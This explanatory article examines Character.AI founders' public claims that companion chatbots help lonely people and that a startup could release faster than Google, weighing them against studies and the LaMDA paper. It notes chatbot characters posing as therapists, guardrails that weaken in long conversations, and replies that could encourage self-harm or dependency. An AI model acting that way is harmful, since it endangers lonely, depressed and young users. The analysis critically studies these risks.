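# What Character.AI's founders said about loneliness, companionship and fast release

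## Who founded Character.AI, and when did they speak in public?

Character.AI is an American companion chatbot, a program that converses as a friend, partner or fictional character rather than as a tool for a task. It is available on the web and on phones, and its characters include heroes of video games and animated series, historical figures, imitations of celebrities, and personalities that users have invented. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on a chatbot together at Google, founded the company in November 2021. In several interviews between 2022 and 2024, they (mostly Shazeer) said that the service would help lonely people and that a startup could release it faster than Google would. Plaintiffs and critics have since quoted these statements as evidence of recklessness. How much a quotation can prove depends on who said it, when, and how accurately it was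 recorded.

### The founders' careers

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, and one of his first achievements there was a better spelling corrector for the search engine. He also played a large part in AdWords, Google's very profitable advertising system, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a reprint of a Washington Post interview with both founders. In 2012 he moved to Google Brain, the company's neural network research group, and around 2015 he began working on language modelling, which means training a system, such as a large language model, to predict the next word of a text. On the technology podcast No Priors, in the episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), he said the problem attracted him because it takes one line to define, the web supplies almost endless training text, and a system that predicts well enough can talk about anything.

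Shazeer's best-known work is the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which he wrote with seven colleagues. It introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent, meaning they read text one word at a time and had to finish each step before starting the next. A transformer processes the whole sequence at once, which suits modern chips because they are good at doing many calculations in parallel. It builds something like a table with an entry for every word, and looks back through that table for the relevant entries when predicting the next word. Shazeer said on No Priors that he overheard colleagues in the next cubicle discussing the idea for the transformer, shared their annoyance with recurrent networks, and offered to help.

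De Freitas grew up in Brazil and wrote his first chatbot at nine. He told the Brazilian newspaper O Popular that he dropped it because he could see that the technology of the late 1990s would not scale. He earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of São Paulo, spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, and joined Google in 2016 to work on machine learning for YouTube.

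At Google, De Freitas started Meena, the chatbot that the company later renamed LaMDA. It began as a "20% project", the name for work that Google employees choose themselves and can spend a fifth of their time on. De Freitas had hardly any staff, so he recruited helpers from other teams and asked colleagues for their allowances of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Shazeer told No Priors that he noticed the project on an internal scoreboard, wondered why it had 30 TPU credits, and ended up helping to move it onto much larger models. Contrary Research, an investor research service, dates the two men's first meeting to October 2020; Shazeer, speaking from memory, has put these events in "2019 or 2020". Both co-wrote Google's paper on LaMDA, which listed as a risk that people extend social expectations to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Google would not release the chatbot to the public,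 and the two men left in late 2021.

### The product

The company, whose legal name is Character Technologies, opened a test version of its website to the public on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. It released apps for Apple and Android phones in May 2023, which had more than 1.7 million downloads within a week.

Making a character takes very little work. The user types a name and a greeting, which becomes the character's opening line. Shazeer said on No Priors that this is usually enough for a famous person or a well-known fictional figure, because the model's training data probably already shows what they are like. For somebody more obscure, the user adds a sample conversation to show how the character should talk. The user can then publish the character for others. Memory was a weak point in the early years. In *Universally Accessible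 Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview on the website of the venture capital firm a16z, Shazeer said that the model could take in only a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a user's "lifelong friend" remembered only the last half hour or so.

Character.AI deliberately offered many characters rather than a single assistant. Shazeer argued on No Priors that assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which present one personality to everyone, have to be consistent and offend nobody, and so end up boring. He compared them to the Queen of England and to the elder President Bush, who annoyed broccoli farmers by saying he disliked broccoli. If users invent the personalities, the company does not have to find one that pleases everybody. A line at the top of each chat reminded users that everything the characters said was made up, and Shazeer also mentioned filters against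 pornography and against encouraging people to hurt themselves or others.

People used Character.AI heavily. In April 2023, when the company had 22 employees, Shazeer said that people who sent a message on a given day spent an average of about two hours on the service that day. This average excluded people who had signed up and stopped using it. Fortune (2023) reported that by July one character, "Raiden Shogun and Ei", modelled on a figure in the video game Genshin Impact, had received nearly 133 million messages. It also reported that the users were mostly young.

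### The Google deal and what followed

On 2 August 2024 the company announced that Google would license its technology, rehire both founders and hire some of their staff. MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* reported that Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, would run it for the time being. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI kept its models and service. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, values the deal at $2.7 billion but dates the founders' departure to September 2024, a month too late.

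Parents and state attorneys general then sued over harm to young users. On 12 October 2026 the company petitioned a Delaware court for bankruptcy protection, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After an auction, it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as buyer of the chat service, for over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney as licensee of some of the company's intellectual property, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Both deals were subject to the court's approval.

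By then, both founders had been gone from the company for two years. At Google, Shazeer became one of the leaders of the Gemini models. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, where Dupré confirms he now works. MediaPost reported De Freitas's return to Google in 2024. Dupré also mentions it but names no later employer, so Google is his last confirmed workplace.

### The interviews

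The first interview came three weeks after the website opened, when Tiku (2022) spoke to both founders for the Washington Post article *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. The last was published in Fortune on the day of the Google deal. In *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI*, Garfinkle (2024) described a conversation with Shazeer from a few weeks earlier. Most of the others are from 2023. They include appearances on Aarthi and Sriram's show, a technology podcast; a Sunday Times podcast whose date is uncertain; and 20VC, a venture capital podcast.

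| Date | Outlet | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The Washington Post, by Tiku | Both founders on leaving Google, the public test and its safeguards |
| 5 December 2022 | Company launch post, in Know Your Meme | Shazeer on what conversational AI could do for people |
| January 2023 | Aarthi and Sriram's show | The new service, four months after its opening |
| Date uncertain | Sunday Times podcast | The company and its plans |
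| 13 April 2023 | No Priors | Shazeer on his research, Meena, the product and its users |
| May 2023 | CNBC and Bloomberg | The company, in the month of its mobile app |
| 7 July 2023 | Fortune | The company's growth, with remarks by Shazeer from that spring |
| August 2023 | 20VC | Building the company, for an audience of investors |
| 25 September 2023 (recorded in August) | a16z, by Shazeer and Wang | Larger models, and friendship as a first use for AGI |
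| Undated, after March 2023 | O Popular | De Freitas on his education and early chatbots |
| 2 August 2024 | Fortune, by Garfinkle | Shazeer on AGI and on why language models work |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work people can do. The date for O Popular is inferred from the newspaper's mention of the company's $1 billion valuation, which dates from March 2023.

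These texts vary widely in quality. The newspaper and magazine pieces quote sentences that a reporter selected, often without the question that prompted them. They are good evidence that the founders said those words, but weaker evidence of the context. The Washington Post piece is the best of this group because it covers both men and the whole article survives in The Spokesman-Review. Garfinkle reports at length on Shazeer's doubts about AGI as a goal and his guess that language models work by "divine benevolence", but reports nothing about lonely people. We therefore can't tell from this last interview whether he had changed his mind about them. The launch post survives in Know Your Meme only as a long extract.

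The No Priors transcript covers the full conversation, but it looks like unedited speech-recognition output. It renders Shazeer as "Shaer", Meena as "Mina" and "asymptote" as "Asim tote". The colleague whom Shazeer credits with the idea for the transformer appears as "yakka", presumably Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of the transformer paper. The transcript also lacks speaker names, so readers have to work out from context where a question ends and an answer begins. This is usually easy, but not in the exchange about AGI, so that passage needs checking against the recording before it is quoted.

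Two transcripts of the a16z interview exist, and they differ. A transcript of the video, a16z's *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), includes a complaint that Google "forcibly renamed" Meena and the remark "I was frustrated I couldn't launch at Google". The firm's own transcript is tidier but omits both. The video transcript also has mistakes. It describes Meena as De Freitas's "20th project", while the firm's version has "20% project", which No Priors supports.

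Some of the differences change the meaning. In the firm's version, Shazeer asks what standard anyone would apply to a comic book; in the video transcript, the interviewer asks this and Shazeer answers "Exactly." In the firm's version, he says outright that he wants to push the technology ahead fast because it is "ready for an explosion right now". In the transcript of the a16z video, he says that if he wants to push it ahead fast, an artificial friend is the product to go with, since that is what is ready. The second reading is about which product to choose, and it sounds much less like a manifesto. Only the recording can settle which is right. The wording differs only slightly on the two subjects that later drew most attention, lonely people and the "brand risk" that large companies fear from a product that may say anything, but one version has "we realized" where the other has "I realized".

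The remaining appearances were also spoken, and their recordings take precedence over any printed quotation. Shazeer's tone can also be hard to interpret because he often jokes. Asked on No Priors how the company would earn money, he said that it would lose money on every user and make it up in volume, then clarified that he was joking. Elad Gil, one of the No Priors hosts, had invested in Character.AI, and so had a16z. These were friendly conversations between a founder and his backers, which may be why he spoke so freely.

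### How little De Freitas said

De Freitas has said very little in public. The main source is a Washington Post article, which quotes him directly for about sixty words. He compared the warning above each chat to a film's notice that its story is based on real events, because the audience knows it is watching entertainment and can enjoy it without being "too afraid" of the downsides. "We're trying to educate people as well," he said, since the company was introducing the technology to the world. He also said he had encouraged his mother, who was learning English, to practise on Character.AI. She is slow to take up new technology, and he said he had her in his heart as he worked and hoped that making things easier for her would help everyone.

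None of those sentences is about loneliness or explains why the company should release quickly. On both subjects, the article only paraphrases De Freitas jointly with Shazeer. They said they had left Google to get the technology into as many hands as possible, and they pointed to a user whom a chatbot had helped through some emotional struggles. The article's sentence about isolated and lonely people is Shazeer's. In O Popular, De Freitas also recalls why he gave up his childhood chatbot. The launch post of December 2022 refers to "my co-founder Daniel de Freitas", so it is also in Shazeer's voice, and Shazeer appeared alone on No Priors and in the a16z interview. On the public record, the views on companionship and fast release attributed to the founders are mostly Shazeer's.

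## What did they say about loneliness, and does the evidence support it?

Shazeer's broadest claim about loneliness was that the technology would be "super, super helpful to a lot of people who are lonely or depressed". Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, quoted it in October 2024 in an article about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user who had killed himself that February. Roose wrote that Shazeer had said it "on a podcast last year", meaning 2023, but did not name the podcast or quote the surrounding sentences.

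It is still uncertain which podcast this was. The remark does not appear in the transcript of No Priors or in either transcript of the a16z talk. Nor is it in Deciphr's *Spending $2M to Train a Single AI Model*, a machine-made summary of the 20VC interview, though a summary leaves out most of a conversation. Two podcast episodes from early 2023 are better candidates, but only the recordings can confirm whether either contains the remark. The first is The Sunday Times' *Character.ai's Noam Shazeer*, which the Audible listing dates to 24 February 2023 and shows as having a discussion of virtual therapists starting at fifteen minutes. The second is the January episode of Aarthi and Sriram's Good Time Show, *Dig into the research breakthroughs behind ChatGPT*. Its notes list parasocial interactions among the topics, and its last chapter is titled "What do humans want from AI?"

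Shazeer was making a prediction ("It's going to be"), but without the surrounding sentences, nobody can tell whether he meant Character.AI as it then was or later chatbots. He also used the word "depressed" here. In Tiku's article, on No Priors and in the a16z talk, he spoke of people who were lonely, isolated or troubled, and did not mention depression. The difference matters because a product might relieve loneliness, the painful feeling of having too little human contact, without helping with depression, which is an illness.

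### From isolated people to imaginary friends

Loneliness was part of Shazeer's case for the product from the beginning. When he explained to Tiku in October 2022 why he had left Google, he said he had wanted to build something for "millions and billions of people", and added that millions were "feeling isolated or lonely", especially during the pandemic.

In April 2023, the hosts of No Priors asked him whether users wanted friends, fiction or something new. He began with role-playing games, video game characters and influencers, then said the company also saw "a lot of people using it cuz they're lonely or troubled". He said many people have no one to talk to. The uses overlapped, so somebody might post that a video game character was now their therapist. He gave no figures, so "a lot" could be a small share of a large number of users.

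One host then asked how well the models could express emotion. Shazeer answered that this probably doesn't take much intelligence, since a dog is great for emotional support despite having "pretty lousy linguistic capabilities". He said people were using the characters for emotional support and relationships, "which is just terrific". The comparison answers the host's question quite well, because it gives a reason to think that even a modest model can comfort someone. But it is a poor guide to safety, because a chatbot, unlike a dog, can use language to give bad advice or agree with someone who says that life is not worth living.

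Shazeer returned to the game character in August, on 20VC. In the clip *Why is Character AI used by 20M people every day?* (2023), he said the company had put up a psychologist character as an example and it got "a little bit of use". He heard far more often from users who had used a video game character as a therapist and felt better for it. "We had no idea that was going to go on," he said, and he described a huge demand for some mix of entertainment, companionship and emotional support "that we were totally not experts in". He seems not to have foreseen which characters people would confide in, but the surprise can't have been complete, since he had been talking about lonely people for almost a year and the company had itself offered a psychologist.

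Even a small share of Character.AI's use could amount to a lot of conversation. Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, reported that a character named Psychologist had received 30 million messages by early July, roughly 0.15% of the 20 billion messages that users had sent by late summer. The character introduced itself with "Hello, I'm a Psychologist", under a stock photo of a smiling therapist. Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, told Metz that this was worrying, because a psychologist is a trained professional and "this thing almost certainly is not that". Shazeer said on 20VC that the company should release something general and respect its users' agency. That principle is reasonable for a tool with no preset character, but harder to apply to a character that presents itself as a professional, even with a notice above the chat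 that everything is made up.

In the same interview, Shazeer suggested how a chatbot might permanently reduce loneliness. According to Deciphr, he said that many people lack friends because of social anxiety, and that a chatbot lets them practise. He said it was up to them whether they then connected with people or got into the habit of talking to machines. This is the easiest of his claims about loneliness to test, because if he was right, people who use companion chatbots should over time see more of other people.

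Shazeer gave the best-known version of his argument in the a16z talk, when the interviewer, Sarah Wang, asked him to confirm that users spent two hours a day on the service. He explained it by pointing to entertainment, an industry worth two trillion dollars a year, whose "dirty secret" is that it consists of "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". He said people watch television or follow celebrities because they form parasocial relationships, which are attachments to someone who does not know them. Everybody does this, he said, and there are billions of lonely people. He called that "a very, very cool problem" and "a cool first use case for AGI".

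So the argument runs from an existing habit to a better product. People already spend much of their lives with characters who can't answer them, so they will want characters who can. On No Priors he had described the improvement more concretely: a fan in a chat with a thousand others might get one reply an hour from an online performer, whereas a private copy of the performer replies every time. As a forecast of demand, this was good. As a reason to expect that the product would be good for lonely people, it has a gap, because the reply is exactly what makes the new relationship different from the old one. A television character says the same lines to every viewer, and an editor has seen the script. A chatbot responds to whatever a lonely person has just confessed, in words that nobody has read beforehand. Familiar experience with soap operas and pop stars therefore says little about the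 risk. (In the same answer Shazeer called an AI friend "just entertainment", as part of his case for a fast release.)

"Billions" was also a high estimate. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge cites official British figures for 2023, in which 7.1% of adults reported chronic loneliness. If that rate held for everyone on Earth, fewer than 600 million people would be chronically lonely. The total reaches billions only if it includes people who are occasionally lonely, and they have less need of an artificial friend. In the same figures, people aged 16 to 29 were nearly four times as likely to be chronically lonely as those over 70. That supports Shazeer's case, though he did not make this point, because Character.AI's users were mostly young.

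### "Replacing your mom"

The earliest dated version of this line is in the title of the Sunday Times episode of 24 February 2023, "Replacing Google - and your mom". The title does not show how Shazeer phrased it or what prompted it. The first full version is in Metz's article, for which she interviewed him in Palo Alto that spring. "I joke that we're not going to replace Google," he told her. "We're going to replace your mom." He quickly added, "We don't want to replace anybody's mom."

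He was joking and said so. The words "I joke that" also suggest he had made the joke before, which fits the February title. He may have used it earlier in a pitch to investors. StationLM's *Noam Shazir*, a machine-made index of podcasts, lists a May 2026 episode of Laurie Segall's show *Mostly Human* as placing the line in such a pitch. This is plausible because Character.AI was raising money in early 2023, but no record from the time confirms it.

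Shazeer's joke can still show how he thought about the product. People kept asking whether chatbots would replace Google's search engine, and he was saying that his company wanted to offer something else, more like a person who listens and gives advice. He also described the product that way when he was being serious. But the joke is not evidence that he planned to replace parents, because he denied it immediately afterward.

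### Two hours a day

Shazeer gave this figure on No Priors when a host remarked that some people used the service for many hours a day. The average covered only people who had sent a message that day, and he called it "pretty wild". In the a16z talk, Wang gave the number, for "daily active users", and Shazeer immediately began talking about imaginary friends without confirming it.

An average of this kind gives extra weight to the heaviest users, because they are the most likely to turn up on any given day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100 users. Ten use it every day for 150 minutes, and the other ninety use it one day a month for 20 minutes. On a typical day, all ten heavy users and about three of the others appear. These thirteen people spend a total of 1,560 minutes, an average of two hours each, yet the average over all 100 users is under 16 minutes a day. The figure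 is therefore compatible with a small, intensely attached group and a large number of people who hardly care, but it can't show how big the attached group was.

By October 2024 the company was using a lower number. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told Roose that the average user spent more than an hour a day on the platform. He did not explain how the company defined an average user, so this does not show that use had halved.

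Shazeer called the two hours "a great metric that people are finding some sort of value", though he conceded that it was hard to pin down what the value was. He had a point, since the service was free, nobody had to use it, and people had plenty of other things to do. But someone who can't stop also spends two hours, so time spent isn't enough to tell value from dependence. One would also need to know whether users wanted to cut down, whether they slept and saw their friends, and how they felt when they couldn't log in. Roose found some evidence of how they felt on the Character.AI forum on Reddit, where users often described themselves as "obsessed" or "addicted" and some felt abandoned when the app went down, though people who post there are probably more attached to the app than most users.

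The company also had a commercial reason to welcome long sessions. a16z predicted in *Investing in Character.AI* (2023) that the winners in AI would be companies that feed "user engagement back into their underlying model" to keep improving the product. Long sessions were useful to Character.AI in this way whether or not they helped the user.

### What the studies have found

The strongest support for Shazeer comes from experiments on short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Harvard Business School researcher Julian De Freitas (not the founder Daniel De Freitas) and colleagues, reports several. In one, people who talked with a companion chatbot felt less lonely afterwards. They improved about as much as people who talked with another person, and more than people who watched YouTube videos. In another, using a chatbot over a week consistently reduced participants' loneliness.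 Feeling heard by the chatbot seemed to matter most. This is good evidence that the comfort users reported to Shazeer was real, but a week is too short to show what happens when talking to a chatbot becomes a habit.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports less encouraging results from a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants ended the month a little less lonely but socialised a little less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show that chatbot use caused either change. Participants assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but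 they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, which is the finding most relevant to the two-hours figure. The random assignment can't show whether heavy use caused this, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Still, Shazeer's idea that a chatbot gives people practice for human company implies that heavy users should become more sociable, and there was no sign of that. ChatGPT is also a general assistant, and a character who plays a friend or lover might have stronger effects in either direction.

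In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats (4,363 sessions in all). People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the service for companionship, so Shazeer was right about whom it would attract. But those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The association was stronger among people who used it intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first, and unhappy people may well seek out a companion. Even so, the study found no benefit in the group Shazeer expected his product to help.

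It is less clear how often chatbots replace human company. In the Bennett School's British survey of 750 people, nearly one in twenty said they relied on AI for emotional support, and one in fifty had chosen to spend time with an AI companion instead of a real person. The second figure is about fifteen people, too few to draw conclusions about who makes that choice.

The most encouraging result for depression comes from a different sort of product, Therabot, which its developers trained on therapeutic conversations written with expert help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) compared Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, Therabot users with depression had improved more than the waiting-list group by about 0.85 standard deviations, which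 is a large effect. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing, but the result shows that a chatbot can help depressed people under supervision.

Shazeer had decided not to build anything so specialised. When Wang mentioned startups making chatbots only for mental health, he replied that a particular use tempts developers into "writing particular rules" that don't generalise. Character.AI's users made therapist characters anyway. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested some of them and found that their guardrails, the built-in limits on what a chatbot will say, could weaken as a conversation went on, which is a particular problem for a service whose attraction is long conversations. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher who has studied companion apps,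 told Roose that she did not think them inherently dangerous, but that "there's evidence that it's dangerous for depressed and chronically lonely users", who are nearly the same people Shazeer had expected to benefit.

Maples added people going through change to her list, and said teenagers are often among them. The trials by De Freitas, Fang and Heinz all recruited adults, so they can't show whether a companion chatbot helps or harms a lonely fourteen-year-old. Character.AI accepted users from age 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe. In October 2024, Ruoti declined to tell Roose how many users were under 18.

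## Why did they want to release quickly when Google would not?

De Freitas and Shazeer spent much of 2020 and 2021 trying to get Google to release their chatbot to the public. They failed, and Shazeer's later remarks about speed are mostly about that failure.

### From Meena to LaMDA

De Freitas started the side project that became Meena around 2018, while he was working on YouTube. Outsiders first learned of it in January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. De Freitas published as Adiwardana, the last part of his surname. Meena was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Raters judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a vague reply like "I don't know"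 makes sense almost anywhere. On the average of these two measures, neither of which covered safety, Meena scored 79%, people 86% and the best of the older chatbots 56%.

Google did not let the public try the chatbot, and De Freitas co-signed the explanation. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the company blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of safety and bias challenges. They also thanked Shazeer for his help, so Contrary Research's date of October 2020 for his first meeting with De Freitas looks too late.

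Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what happened inside Google. The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like that of OpenAI's GPT-2, which had gone to researchers before the public. Google's leadership refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. This comes from Gaurav Nemade, a co-author of the Meena paper who was a product manager on the chatbot until 2020. Some employees were also thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

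Shazeer then joined the project, and the team rebuilt the chatbot as LaMDA, whose biggest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. From 2020 the two men tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and they later asked for a public demo. They told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers, a different pitch from the one about imaginary friends. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve a demo. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two recorded conversations on stage, in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane. When the pair were preparing to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release.

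### Brand risk or safety?

Shazeer gave a different explanation when a host of No Priors asked why Google had not released LaMDA. He said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything". He added that he "would guess" it came down to how much the company was risking compared with how much it had to gain, and that a startup could move faster.

The host then asked Shazeer whether he and De Freitas had simply looked at each other one day and decided to get it out there. "Pretty much," Shazeer said. He explained that they had noticed other people find investors and just start, so they decided to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". He was describing the decision to found a company. The host had not asked how much testing the company would do before launching, and Shazeer did not mention it.

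The phrase "maximally accelerate" comes from a similar answer. In their a16z talk, Wang asked Shazeer why he had left Google after almost twenty years. Shazeer talked about improving language models, the money needed to make them bigger, and LaMDA's popularity among Google's staff. He said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", then said, "Let's do a startup, and let's maximally accelerate." He did not say what they would accelerate. Since he began the answer with his wish to "push technology forward", he probably meant both research and release. He did not mention dropping safeguards or set any limit on speed. Moments later, Wang asked whether he feared that AGI would destroy the world, and he joked that a four-month global pause was needed until his company had enough chips to train its next model.

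Google's leaders partly confirmed his explanation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, cited "reputational risk" as a reason for caution, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They also feared answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Dean said Google was "moving more conservatively than a small startup", as quoted in BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*.

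Fortune (2023) reported that US Justice Department lawyers at Google's antitrust trial accused the company of holding back its chatbot to protect its search monopoly. Google's executives testified that they had been slow because the technology was dangerous. Both sides were arguing a case, so neither account is conclusive.

Google could have had all these motives at once, because a chatbot that misleads or insults people both harms them and embarrasses its owner. Leaving Google would mostly remove the brand risk, since a startup has no famous brand to damage, but an unsafe program would be just as unsafe at the new company. On this point Nemade's account is the better evidence, because he named the standard that Meena had failed, while Shazeer was guessing at Google's reasons.

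### A startup has less to lose

Shazeer gave four arguments for speed in his interviews, and the simplest was that a startup risks less than Google does. This correctly describes the two companies' incentives, and Dean said nearly the same thing, but it addresses only the risk to the company. Bad advice does a user the same harm whether it comes from a large company or one with 22 employees, and a company that loses little from a mistake has less reason to prevent it. Tiku noted in 2022 that engineers at smaller companies were freer to push ahead, "which could lead to fewer safeguards".

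A small company has one safety advantage because its mistakes reach fewer people. Character.AI logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks, a tiny number compared with Google Assistant's audience. But the advantage shrinks as the company gains users. The Decoder later reported about 5 million app users and more than 200 million visits a month.

### The friend and the doctor

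In the a16z talk, Shazeer also argued that some products need less care than others. Anyone launching an AI doctor would have to go slowly and make sure it told patients nothing untrue, he said, "but friends you can do really fast." He saw a friend as entertainment, where making things up is "a feature". He had said much the same in April, when the No Priors hosts asked about hallucinations, false statements that language models make confidently. "I kinda like hallucinations," he told them, though he expected researchers to solve the problem.

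He wanted to move at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". Wang remarked that self-driving cars have to meet a different standard from an AI friend, and the conversation turned to what standard anybody applies to a comic book. (The two transcripts differ on both remarks.)

The distinction between friend and doctor is sensible up to a point, and Google's researchers drew a similar one. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, measured "groundedness", the share of replies with claims about the outside world that a reliable source could support. They exempted claims the chatbot made about a persona it was improvising, such as "I baked three cakes last week", because there is nothing to check. They also suggested that applications might need different levels of safety and accuracy, depending on their risks and benefits.

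But they scored safety separately from groundedness, and Shazeer's argument leaves safety out. The replies they classed as unsafe included ones that promoted self-harm or eating disorders, gave medical advice, or described sex explicitly. Many such replies contain no false statements, for example when a character encourages a teenager's plan to stop eating.

Shazeer had good reason to see this, since he had said four months earlier that users were treating video game characters as therapists. Those users were treating a friend as something close to a doctor, without the care he thought a doctor required. They could also ask a character whether to stop taking their medication, which they could not do with a comic book.

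His remark about five years also left out the options between releasing immediately and waiting until every problem was solved. De Freitas's team had proposed one of them, a limited release, at Google. Character.AI could have started with researchers, or with adults only.

### The safeguards and the LaMDA paper's warnings

On No Priors, one of the hosts brought up safety as an obvious reason for Google's delay and asked how Character.AI handled it, quoting the notice that everything characters say is made up. "Exactly right," Shazeer answered, and said the company wanted users to know that they were reading fiction and should look up any facts they needed somewhere reliable. He also mentioned filters against encouraging people to hurt themselves or others, and against pornography. He said there had been "a bit of protest around that", apparently meaning the block on pornography.

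Tiku found other precautions at the launch. An "AI" button beside each character's name also displayed a warning that everything was made up, and when she asked characters which race was best, they gave similar answers about equality. The company had removed a Hitler character. When she asked about restrictions on creating such characters, Shazeer said the company was working on it, but he also defended some disturbing characters, saying a trainee therapist might need to practise on a bot that acts suicidal.

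So his practice was more careful than his argument about friends and doctors, because a filter against self-harm guards against a danger unrelated to false information. He did not explain how the filters worked or how often they failed.

The LaMDA paper describes how Google built a filter of this kind. Testers held about 8,000 conversations with the chatbot and tried to provoke it in some of them. Other people rated the replies against the safety rules, and the researchers trained the model to predict those ratings. LaMDA then drafted several replies, discarded any with a poor predicted score, and sent the best of the rest. This improved safety considerably, but Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their models were still far below human performance.

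Their testing also had gaps that matter for a companion chatbot. Most testers found common problems but missed rare ones. The safety conversations lasted only five to ten exchanges, and the paper's breakdown of participants by age starts at 18. Character.AI's users could be as young as 13, and active users averaged about two hours a day on it.

Two of the paper's warnings apply to companionship almost directly. The first is that the safety score could not capture slow harms such as "developing a dependency relation", for which the paper cites a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA. The second is that people bring social expectations to a humanlike system "even when explicitly aware that they are not human", and may respond to its personal disclosures with their own. A notice that everything is made up can correct a false belief, but on this evidence it would not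 stop someone from becoming attached. De Freitas's comparison with a film's disclaimer has the same weakness.

The paper came out in January 2022, eight months before Character.AI's website opened. Both founders are among its roughly sixty authors, which does not prove that either man wrote these passages or thought much about them. But neither could easily claim that nobody had raised the problem. Tiku also quoted the passage on social expectations in the article for which she interviewed them both.

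### Letting users find the uses

Shazeer also argued that users often know "way better than you do" what the technology is for. He said on No Priors that the aim was to "get something out there" and let people decide. De Freitas told Fortune that the goal was for everyone to have a "deeply personalized, super intelligence to help them live their best lives".

What happened after launch supported the claim that designers cannot predict how people will use their product. The Decoder lists travel planning, programming advice and language tutoring among the intended uses at launch, whereas users preferred popular fictional characters and romantic role-play. But a company that cannot foresee how people will use its product also cannot test those uses in advance, so its users are the first to discover which ones are harmful.

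Rare failures also add up. If one reply in a million had been seriously harmful (an invented rate), the 20 billion messages users had sent by the time of the a16z talk would have led to roughly 20,000 such replies. A company that releases an open-ended product therefore needs to watch closely what people do with it. In April 2023, 21 of the company's 22 employees were engineers. Some may well have worked on safety, but Shazeer's "priority number one" was to make the service available to the general public.

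### Paying for larger models

In his most ambitious argument, Shazeer told Wang that the biggest improvement in language models would come from scale, and asked whether somebody could spend a billion or a trillion dollars on one instead of a million. Character.AI's model at the time had cost about $2 million in computing to train. To attract the larger sums, Shazeer argued, a developer had to show "a massively valuable application". Coding was one candidate, but he chose dialogue, which he called the world's number one pastime.

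On No Priors, he said that people were dying of diseases technology could cure, and that he wanted those cures "as soon as possible". He planned to build larger AI models to speed up medical progress instead of working on medicine directly. He expected the company to keep improving both its product and its model, because the product's quality depended on the model's intelligence, and revenue from a huge number of users would pay for the computing.

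If AI does cure diseases, an earlier cure saves lives, which is a serious reason to hurry AI research but a much weaker reason to release Character.AI quickly. Larger companies were already building larger models, and ChatGPT appeared less than three months after Character.AI's website opened. A few more months of testing at a small startup would hardly have delayed a cure for cancer. The people chatting with the characters also bore the risk, while most of the benefit would go to future patients.

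Making a model bigger also does not by itself make it a safer companion. Thoppilan and colleagues found that size alone improved the quality of LaMDA's conversation but did little for its safety, which improved only when they trained for it. The founders also pursued the plan to fund bigger models from the product only briefly. The company introduced a $10 monthly subscription in May 2023, and fifteen months later both men were back at Google.

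### Google's own release

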